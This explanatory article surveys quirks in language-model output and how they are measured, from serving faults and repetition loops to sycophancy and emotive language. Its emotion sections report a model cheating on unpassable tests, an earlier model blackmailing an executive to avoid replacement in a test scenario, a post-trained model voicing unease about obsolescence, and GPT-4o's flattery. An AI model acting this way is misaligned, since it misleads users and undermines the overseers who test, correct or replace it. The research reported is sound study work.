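An obvious test is to remove the odd words and see whether accuracy falls. Jozdien, a commenter who was finishing a paper on unreadable reasoning, expected a small fall even if the words weren't part of the reasoning, partly because the model would be working from text unlike what it normally writes. A small fall would therefore fit several of the explanations. It would help to compare it with the effect of removing the same number of ordinary words, which also makes the text unfamiliar.

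Accidental reward currently seems the simplest explanation of how the words got into the traces, because it requires only the rough credit assignment of the usual algorithms. Self-reinforcement could explain the long runs, with training making the first "disclaim" more likely and each repetition then raising the probability of another. Both explanations are compatible with 1a3orn's suggestion that a word could begin as an accident, survive because it helps the model abandon a failed approach, and eventually become a useful part of its reasoning.

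### Repeated tool calls

An agent can repeat actions as well as words. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported repeated tool calls in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, counting any call made more than once with the same arguments. That definition would also include some sensible behaviour, such as rerunning a program's tests after fixing an error. A stricter measure would count a repeated call only if nothing relevant had changed since the previous one.

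Self-reinforcement could contribute here too, since earlier tool calls stay in the context and the model can copy them. Low temperature is a less likely cause. According to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型今日下线，替换为 V2.6-Pro 后将支持多模态理解* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from October, Xiaomi's service fixes the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.95 in thinking mode. If the same rule applied in September, users couldn't have caused the repetition in that mode by choosing a low temperature.

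Top-p sampling with a value of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. If a single token has a probability of 95% or more, the sampler picks it every time, even at temperature 1. Once self-reinforcement has made every token of a repeated call that likely, random sampling can no longer break the loop.

### Exclamation marks from a software fault

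A response made up entirely of exclamation marks usually suggests a technical fault, though exclamation marks in ordinary replies may be learned enthusiasm. *VLLM for Qwen 2.5 72B produces all !!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!! outputs*, by manitadayon, describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B that produced only exclamation marks, whatever the prompt. The user had reduced the model's parameters to 4 bits each and was running it in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

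This kind of compression, called quantisation, saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 36 at 4 bits. Software can also quantise the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model needn't calculate them again. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (2026) describes a model for images and text that also produced an endless run of exclamation marks, and traces the problem to a fault in how vLLM stored this cache in an 8-bit format.

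Quantisation software usually divides each number by a scale before storing it and multiplies by the same scale when reading it back. One common 8-bit format can't hold a number above 448. If the scale is 4, the number 1,000 becomes 250, which the format rounds to 256, so the software reads it back as 1,024, an error of 2.4%. If the scale is 1, the software may have to cut 1,000 and every other number above 448 down to 448, which erases the differences between them.

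Errors in the cache are especially damaging because the model uses it to generate every new token. If they erase most of the information about the prompt, the model may calculate nearly the same probabilities at each step and keep repeating the same token. A failed calculation can also produce an invalid value, called "not a number", which then spreads through later calculations. The output may then depend on how the software handles that value rather than on anything the model learned.

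Running the same model in different software can help locate the fault. In *Gibberish output from NVFP4 quantized Ministral on VLLM 0.19.2rc1.dev205+g07351e088*, a user reports that a quantised Ministral model wrote coherent responses in Transformers but gibberish in vLLM. Because the model was the same in both, the fault is more likely to lie in vLLM or its settings than in the model's training. By contrast, manitadayon's report doesn't show whether the problem arose during quantisation or in vLLM.

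Some faults produce readable sentences. A user in *vLLM generating repeated/duplicate responses* asked why some people are good and others bad, then why men earn more than women, and both times got the reply "World economy is really bad these days due to war." Penalising repeated tokens didn't help, but the problem disappeared when the user switched to another program, llama.cpp. This is weaker evidence of a fault in vLLM than the Ministral case. Llama.cpp generally uses its own model files, so the switch may also have changed the quantisation. If both questions were part of one conversation, self-reinforcement could also have contributed.

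A fault can also be intermittent and look like a habit of tone. *Vllm on new H20-3e Nvidia has occasional abnormal character* describes a Qwen model that often ended its replies with an unbroken stream of emoji, such as set squares and laboratory flasks. According to a reply to the report, other users had the same problem on that type of Nvidia chip, and updating a software library had fixed similar problems for some of them. The reply gives no confirmed cause.

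### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act together. Training can make a phrase more likely, a low temperature can make the model pick it consistently, and self-reinforcement can then produce a loop. It helps to change one thing at a time and collect several responses, since a loop or an intermittent fault can disappear by chance. The table gives the most likely result of each test. A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text.

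| Test | Trained habit | Repetition loop | Sampling setting | Serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the response from the beginning | The phrase appears in otherwise normal text | Normal text gives way to the same words or actions | Either of these patterns | Often nonsense from the first token |
| Try unrelated prompts | The phrase keeps appearing in places where it fits grammatically | Only some prompts cause it, often hard ones | Responses vary little when the same prompt is repeated | Often the same output for every prompt |
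| Raise the temperature from 0 to the developer's recommended value | The phrase remains common | Loops become rarer, but some may remain | The problem largely disappears | Little or no change |
| Add a repetition penalty | The phrase still appears in new conversations | The loop often breaks | A loop often breaks, but a fixed opening remains | Often no change |
| Run the same model file in other software with the same settings | The habit remains | The loop usually remains | The problem remains | The problem disappears if the original software caused it |
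| Run the model without quantisation | The habit usually remains | The loop may remain | The problem usually remains | The problem disappears if quantisation caused it |

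## Enthusiasm, distress and other emotive language

Exclamation marks in a chat model's otherwise coherent replies are usually part of a friendly register, much of which developers build on purpose. Training can also push that register further than they intended, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. Training can even produce emotive language that nobody would have chosen, such as the passages in which Google's Gemini called itself a disgrace.

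### Designing a personality

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, OpenAI said it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. It conceded that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects, and that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. The document became public by accident in late 2025, when a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of it, although it wasn't in the system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirming that the company had used it in training, including supervised learning. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full text, over 35,000 tokens long, as Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude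 Mythos Preview says that post-training aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values. Training also uses crowd workers' preferences, so the constitution probably isn't the only source of Claude's tone.

Developers can adjust the register further in the system prompt. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic added a passage telling Claude that it needn't apologise to people who insult it. ChatGPT's optional personalities, such as Nerdy, also relied on system prompts. A setting for warmth or emoji can work by adding a line to the prompt whenever the user changes the setting.

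Instructions about tone take little effort to add and are easy to reverse, but they can also change what a model will say. In July 2025, after xAI's Grok had posted offensive replies on X, the company tested parts of Grok's instructions separately to find the cause. Willison reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. One was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and xAI concluded that the lines had led the model to ignore its core values in order to be engaging. Another was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people, so the request for an engaging tone wasn't solely responsible.

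### Hesitations in a synthetic voice

ChatGPT's 2026 voice model uses spoken filler. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, a reporter counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes of talking to three of its voices. Maple, a cheerful voice, said "hmmm" 20 times in about five minutes. Vale, a British voice, said "hmmm" less often but favoured long versions of "sure" and "yeah". Arbor, also British, made fewer such noises but paused in odd places.

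People say "hmm" partly because they need time to think. The reporter argues that ChatGPT doesn't need this time and that the sounds are meant to make the exchange feel like a conversation. This is her interpretation, not OpenAI's. The sounds could also cover short delays while the system prepares its reply.

The count has no human baseline, and she had set out to count things that irritated her. But the sounds seemed to affect her. She began by testing the voices with prompts and ended up chatting about her week, even though she still disliked the fillers and never believed she was talking to a person. If other users react similarly, fillers could succeed in getting people to talk more while still annoying them.

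### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

For updates like this, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. Several of the changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

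Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of a main score and an approval score. A frank answer gets 1.0 on the main score and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 and 0.9.

| Weights (main, approval) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking of the same two answers. According to the formula for the RLHF optimum, with a beta of 0.05, the first set of weights would divide the odds of the flattering answer by about 13, and the second would multiply them by about 5. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

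The company's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so a model trained to win approval would do well. Safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

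The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

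In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up has the same limitation as a preference pair, since people may like being told once that they're right even if constant validation serves them badly. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy remains uncertain.

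Some people wanted GPT-4o's manner back. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion with the company, though users may have missed other things about it besides its manner. That November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as "more conversational" than its earlier chat model.

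Excessive validation also persists in some subjects. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Gemini's self-deprecation

In June 2025, an X user posted a screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. PC Gamer reports that while another user was trying to fix a bug, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

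On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Windows Central reports that Google DeepMind told Ars Technica it had already made updates to address the problem and was working on a permanent fix.

Self-reinforcement could explain the 86 repetitions. But calling the episode a looping bug doesn't explain why Gemini started writing about disgrace, because a model can loop just as easily on a line of code.

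*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) found that such language also appears without a loop. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic competes with Google, which makes Gemma, but others can check the tests that used open models. The researchers gave nine models a task and then rejected every answer for several turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests or questions such as the capital of France. They collected 4,000 responses from each model and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. When GPT-5-mini rated 260 of the responses again, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

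Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the most extreme responses. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations about impossible puzzles reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At worst, its output broke down into capital letters, exclamation marks and strings of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were also highly self-critical, including an apology for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle", but they stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nothing stronger than an occasional "ugh", and GPT-5.2's responses remained almost entirely technical.

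An apology can be appropriate after several rejections, so the right score isn't necessarily zero. But the other models received the same rejections, which makes it hard to attribute Gemma's responses to the situation alone.

To see whether post-training was the cause, Soligo and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, so the researchers supplied the start of a reply and had each model continue it. They took these openings from 20 frustrated Gemma replies and paraphrased them to remove some of Gemma's style. When they cut a reply off after 20 tokens, before any emotion had appeared, Gemma's instruct version introduced strong negative emotion in 6% of continuations, its base version in 2%, and the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo in none.

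The base models were more alike. Given an ordinary question and an opening that already contained emotional language, they continued with strong negative emotion in 5% (Qwen), 8% (Gemma) and 14% (OLMo) of cases. Post-training then reduced frustration in OLMo and Qwen and increased it in Gemma, but the researchers couldn't tell which part of Google's post-training caused the increase. Openings taken from Gemma's replies, even after paraphrasing, may also have drawn more emotion from Gemma than from the other models.

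They reversed it by training Gemma with DPO on only 280 pairs, each with a calm reply as the preferred response and a frustrated one as the rejected response. The average share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to questions unlike those in the training data. But when they had the retrained model continue a reply that was already deep in a spiral, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

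### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it writes emotively. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues searched for a praise direction. Anthropic applied the same idea to character traits, such as sycophancy and "evilness", in its 2025 work on persona vectors.

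For emotions, the researchers chose 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, all about a character who feels that emotion, and recorded its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. The vector for an emotion *e* is

*v*(e) = (average activation over stories about *e*) − (average over all the emotions)

They then removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to make the vectors less likely to reflect anything unrelated to emotion.

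The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" vector, although the user still sounded happy. The vectors were also linked to tone. The "sad" vector directly made an exclamation mark less likely, and the "loving" vector made a heart symbol more likely.

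Much of the tone appears to be settled before a reply begins. The researchers measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before Claude's reply, and compared them with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens. Across eight prompts, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.59 when they measured at the end of the user's message. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues had found that the widespread form of the goblin habit depended on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

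Sofroniew and colleagues also added the vectors to the model's activations to test whether they affected its behaviour or were only correlated with it. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally suggested that this was coincidence and offered a way to test the idea. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and finished with a yellow heart. This trade-off helps explain why a developer might struggle to remove undeserved validation without losing warmth.

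The vectors also changed what Claude did. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In a fictional scenario where an assistant could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, an earlier version of the model did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% with some "desperate" added and never with some "calm" added. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

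The emotional tone of the text did not reliably indicate these effects. In one cheating transcript with "desperate" added, the writing showed no clear sign of emotion. When the researchers suppressed "calm", Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" before cheating and celebrated afterwards with a party emoji. Two models could therefore be equally prone to cheat under pressure while only one sounds agitated.

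### How post-training changed Claude's tone

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, measuring both just before they replied. Post-training increased activity along vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it along "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the model's general register more than it taught the model to respond differently in particular situations.

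The replies changed too. When told that it was basically perfect, the base version responded that it was flattered, while the finished version responded that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". So post-training doesn't always make a model more exuberant. It seems to have made Claude more subdued here, while Google's post-training made Gemma more prone to distress.

The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions. The researchers give some evidence for this, but they studied only one model, and outsiders can't repeat the steering because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters.

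### What emotive output is evidence of

Emotive output could imitate human writing, reflect a character that post-training has shaped, or result from an internal state that influences behaviour. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments support some version of each.

Imitation of human text is a good explanation of where emotive language comes from. Representing frustration helps a model predict what a frustrated programmer will write after a tenth failed fix. Base models from three families continued distressed replies in broadly similar ways, and the activity along Claude's emotion vectors was largely similar before and after post-training. But imitation alone can't explain why Gemma's replies became more distressed during post-training and OLMo's became calmer.

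A trained character explains those differences better. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the emotion can't be ignored as only a performance, because a model does all its work as an assistant by playing this character, so whatever drives the character also drives the work.

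The steering results are the best evidence that internal states affect behaviour, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the behaviour changed as a result. They call such states functional emotions. Unlike human moods, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotion that a speaker might be hiding. It worked on dialogues similar to its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A consistent tone may therefore come from Claude reactivating similar concepts at each step, although a lasting state could exist in a form that the method missed.

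These findings don't settle whether a model feels anything. Adding "desperate" changed how often Claude cheated, but that could happen whether or not Claude felt desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave the question open, and Soligo and colleagues say their evidence can't distinguish coherent internal states from role-play or learned patterns of text. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview system card that it remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally.

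Asking the model doesn't resolve the matter either, because post-training changes its answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic retiring it, the base version denied having a strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained version said that if it had something like continuous experience, there would be "something unsettling about obsolescence".

People disagree about whether developers should let models express emotions. In an essay that Willison quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that AI should not claim to have feelings, because people may come to believe that it is conscious and demand rights for it. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that training a model not to express emotion could instead teach it to conceal what is driving its behaviour.

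Soligo and colleagues tested whether training Gemma to express less negative emotion also changed its internal representations. Their DPO training worked almost as well when they changed only layers 30 to 35 as when they changed every layer, but failed when they changed only layer 40 onwards. This suggests that the training did more than block emotional words just before output. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. The training therefore seems to have reduced internal representations of negative emotion along with the language, though the researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to hide these representations.

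## How quirks are measured

Long answers have more room for exclamation marks than short ones, so two reasonable ways of counting can give different results for which of two models uses more. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting several figures for each pattern, including one based on a judgement of whether the pattern was out of place.

### Incidence, density and unwarranted use

The basic measures are

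- incidence = responses containing the pattern / all responses
- density = 1,000 × occurrences / total words
- unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one unwarranted occurrence / all responses

Suppose two models each answer 200 requests, and no answer has more than one exclamation mark. A judge then reads the answers with one and decides whether the mark suits the occasion.

| | Model A | Model B |
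|---|---|---|
| Answers with an exclamation mark | 58 (29%) | 24 (12%) |
| Average length in words | 300 | 120 |
| Exclamation marks per thousand words | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Answers with an unwarranted mark | 40 (20%) | 6 (3%) |

Incidence is the share of answers that contain a quirk, so it describes what users encounter. Someone who reads five answers has an 82% chance of seeing at least one exclamation mark from model A and a 47% chance from model B. But A's density, the number of marks relative to the amount of text, is no higher than B's. If A's marks are scattered through the text, cutting its answers to B's length would remove most of the difference in incidence.

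But if A's marks all come from an opening such as "Great question!", shorter answers would still have them. Density can then be misleading, because a model that doubled the length of every answer would halve its density while using the opening just as often. Density is therefore better for measuring favourite words, and incidence for stock openings and closings. Neither measure shows whether a mark was appropriate, so the last row of the table needs a judge.

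The gap in incidence is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 3.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 25 points. This assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If they were ten answers to each of 20 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the interval would be about 2.3 times as wide, from −1 to 35 points. Wu and colleagues therefore advise resampling whole tasks when estimating uncertainty, and grouping the turns of a conversation together.

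Researchers should document exactly what their program counts, including whether it counts inflected forms and repeated hits. A program that counts every "!" will also count the one in "!=" when the output contains code.

### Finding tics nobody has listed

These measures only work for patterns that somebody already suspects. To find new patterns, researchers can count every word and short phrase in a model's output and look for those that are much more common there than in human writing.

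In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 responses per model to creative writing prompts from Reddit and divided each pattern's frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human text. In text from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared at 85,513 times the human rate, "unsettlingly" at 3,833 times and "shimmered" at 2,882 times. After they removed common function words, the three-word sequence "heart hammered ribs" appeared at 1,192 times the human rate. Even models that overused "It's not X, it's Y", one of the most notorious tics, produced it only 6.3 times as often as human writers.

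The largest ratios are the least reliable. If "Elara" appeared once in 100 million words of human text, a second occurrence would halve its ratio. Genre also inflates some ratios. Paech and colleagues compared phrases with human fiction and other literary text, but compared single words with wordfreq, a database of general word frequencies. "Shimmered" is more common in stories than in most other writing, which may account for part of its ratio.

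A more cautious method for rare words is to compare log-odds with a prior. The prior is a small number of imaginary occurrences, *k*, added to both counts, which stops a word from getting an enormous score merely because it is missing from the human text. For a rare word that occurs *a* times in the model's text and *b* times in an equally long human text, the score is approximately

z = ln((a + k) / (b + k)) / √(1 / (a + k) + 1 / (b + k))

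The numerator measures the size of the difference, and the denominator estimates its uncertainty. If *k* is 0.5, a word that the model uses three times and people never use has an infinite plain ratio but a *z* of only 1.3, which could easily be due to chance. A word that the model uses 300 times and people use 100 times has a ratio of 3 and a *z* of 9.5. In fuller versions, *k* depends on how common the word is in a large background collection.

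The method still treats every occurrence of a word as independent, so it would give a very high score to "Deborah", which Llama 3 repeated in a loop within one document. Counting how many responses contain the word would expose that problem.

Researchers can also compare successive releases of a model, or successive checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If both versions answer the same prompts with the same settings, researchers don't need a matched human corpus. Juzek and Ward's LHF-Score used a similar comparison between a base model and its instruct version, and OpenAI first noticed the increase in mentions of goblins by comparing releases. But this method misses tics that are equally common in both versions. An increase also doesn't show that a word is now overused, since it may have been too rare before.

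Whichever comparison researchers use, they need a second sample to confirm their findings. If they test 10,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will appear to differ even if none really does. Testing those 500 on new responses would leave about 25. The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of each difference, because words near the top of the first list are often there partly by luck. Wu and colleagues recommend separate samples for this reason, and say that researchers should check a list learned from one model or genre before applying it to another.

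### The Slop Score

"Slop" is a common name for generic, repetitive AI writing. The EQ-Bench Slop Score, developed by Samuel Paech, combines several signs of slop into one number. According to *Output-Space Search* (2026), which used the score in its experiments, 60% of the weight goes to a fixed list of overused words, 25% to contrasts such as "not X, but Y", and 15% to overused three-word phrases. The program uses text patterns to find possible contrasts, then filters the matches by checking parts of speech.

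*SlopScoreTool* (2026), an independent reimplementation that uses only the first of those two steps, shows the arithmetic. The tool rescales each rate to between 0 and 1 using the range found among models on the EQ-Bench leaderboard. In its example, a text of 180 words scores 68.9 out of 100:

| Component | Rate | Rescaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overused words | 22.22 per thousand words | 0.481 | 28.9 |
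| Contrasts | 2.78 per thousand characters | 1.000 | 25.0 |
| Three-word phrases | 5.56 per thousand words | 1.000 | 15.0 |

These rates come from only four words, three contrasts and one phrase. The phrase accounts for all 15 points available for phrases, and deleting it would lower the score to about 54. According to the tool's documentation, scores are unstable below about 100 words, and because the lists come from essays and creative writing, they may miss the habits of technical prose or flag terms that the subject requires.

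*Learn-skills.dev slop-score*, an unofficial guide to the score, puts human writing at about 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 20, GPT-4o in the upper 40s and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the upper 70s. It gives no sample sizes or test conditions, and newer models have replaced all three models, so these values only roughly indicate the scale.

### How much a ranking depends on its ingredients

People disagree widely about what counts as slop. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), readers labeled texts as slop or not, and agreement between pairs of readers ranged from −0.15 (worse than chance) to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa. The labels still correlated with more specific qualities such as coherence and relevance.

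*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measured excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraph lengths and overused constructions instead of asking for a single verdict. It used 19,928 responses from 18 models, which were given 112 writing tasks up to ten times each. All three researchers worked at Slashy, a software company.

Their measure of repeated openings comes closest to what a regular user notices. For each task, they found the share *p* of the *N* responses that began with the most common sequence of five words. Since even a model that never repeats itself has a *p* of 1/*N*, they calculated

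opening score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

If four of ten replies open with "Thanks for sending this over", the score is 33. The match must be exact, so "Thank you for sending this" counts as a different opening.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the lowest (best) overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6, under the weights the researchers chose. When they drew 500 random sets of weights, Mistral Large came last in 97% of them, but Kimi came first in only 58%, and no set reproduced the full original ranking. The companion website uses a different formula, which gives visitors' votes 40% of the weight. It ranks Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first of the 18 models, while the paper ranks it second from last.

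A few extreme responses can also affect a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually stayed well within the requested length, but three of its replies to one request for 25 to 70 words exceeded 2,000 words. Those replies helped give it the worst length score, 19.2. Capping the penalty for each response would have reduced the score to 8.3.

Some measures failed to detect quirks. In all four kinds of writing tested (emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat), the median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. Newer models may use these words less, or the tasks may rarely call for them. Every model also had a more varied vocabulary than the matching human texts, so a general measure of word variety would have rated all of them as less repetitive than people. Such a measure can't detect the repetition when a model uses a wide vocabulary but opens every email the same way.

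Roongta and colleagues found that models averaged 1.5 to 16.5 em dashes per thousand words, compared with at most 0.041 in the human texts. But the human texts included old tweets and chat messages, and the researchers acknowledge that typography and the age of the texts may explain part of the difference.

### Identifying a model from its text

A classifier can detect differences between models without a list of suspect words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses to the same prompts from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. The network identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

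They then trained and tested classifiers on altered versions of the responses to see where the differences lay.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Response translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Response paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
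| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most responses. A simpler classifier, based on the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5% accuracy. The terms it relied on included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The high accuracy after paraphrasing and translation suggests that models also differ in content and level of detail.

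Sampling settings were much harder to identify from the output. A classifier trained to tell which of five temperatures a Llama model had used was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The classifier can also measure how habits pass between models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). When they fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, a classifier distinguished the copies 98.9% of the time. These results support Milička and colleagues' suspicion that borrowed examples carry a style, though the experiments didn't trace any particular phrase.

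High accuracy means that the models' writing is easy to tell apart, not that it is bad. A model that never uses exclamation marks may be as easy to recognise as one that uses them constantly, and "according to the text" is often a sensible way to begin a summary. A tic that all five models share equally would not help the classifier. Later work, such as *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), extends the question to models that handle other media as well as text.

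### Automated audits

Some behaviours, such as undeserved agreement, have no fixed wording to count, so developers look for them with automated audits. In these audits, one model typically holds many test conversations with the model under study, and that model or another grades the transcripts.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports an average sycophancy score of 1.60 for that model and 1.77 for Claude Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. According to Wu and colleagues, each average comes from about 4,000 investigations. When Opus 5 launched in July, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit.

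An average sycophancy score of 1.60 could come from scores of 1 in 90% of conversations and 7 in the other 10%, or from a mixture of 1s and 2s with no serious failures. Users would probably notice the first pattern much more than the second. The average alone therefore doesn't show what percentage of responses were sycophantic or how serious the failures were.

The difference of 0.17 is unlikely to be due to chance if the investigations are largely independent. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, for instance, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.02. But the test conversations may not resemble ordinary use. The audit also defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement can change independently. The combined score could therefore fall even if one of them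 increased.

### What can distort a comparison

Human texts can make poor baselines. Roongta and colleagues used messages from the chat service Discord as their baseline for workplace chat. Paragraph length varied less in those messages than in the output of any of the 18 models, so every model got a perfect score for paragraph rhythm. In two other genres, the human texts had no usable paragraph breaks, so paragraph rhythm could not be compared.

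English measures also transfer poorly to other languages. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the number of occurrences per thousand words depends on how the software divides the text. Chinese text usually uses a wide exclamation mark, "！", which a search for "!" will miss. A translated list of English tics would miss habits that exist only in Chinese. One user of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, for example, complained that ChatGPT overused connectives meaning "even" and "however". Wu and colleagues recommend using prompts that serve the same purpose in each language and raters who know the language and the task.

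An app may add a hidden system prompt that changes a model's style, such as by asking for warmth or brevity, and may not disclose which model it uses. Results from an app therefore apply to that app on that date, and may not hold for the model elsewhere. Resellers' services can also differ from the developers' own in quantisation, default sampling settings and the handling of system prompts. Roongta and colleagues reached both Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large, the two extremes of their ranking, through other companies' services and didn't check for such differences.

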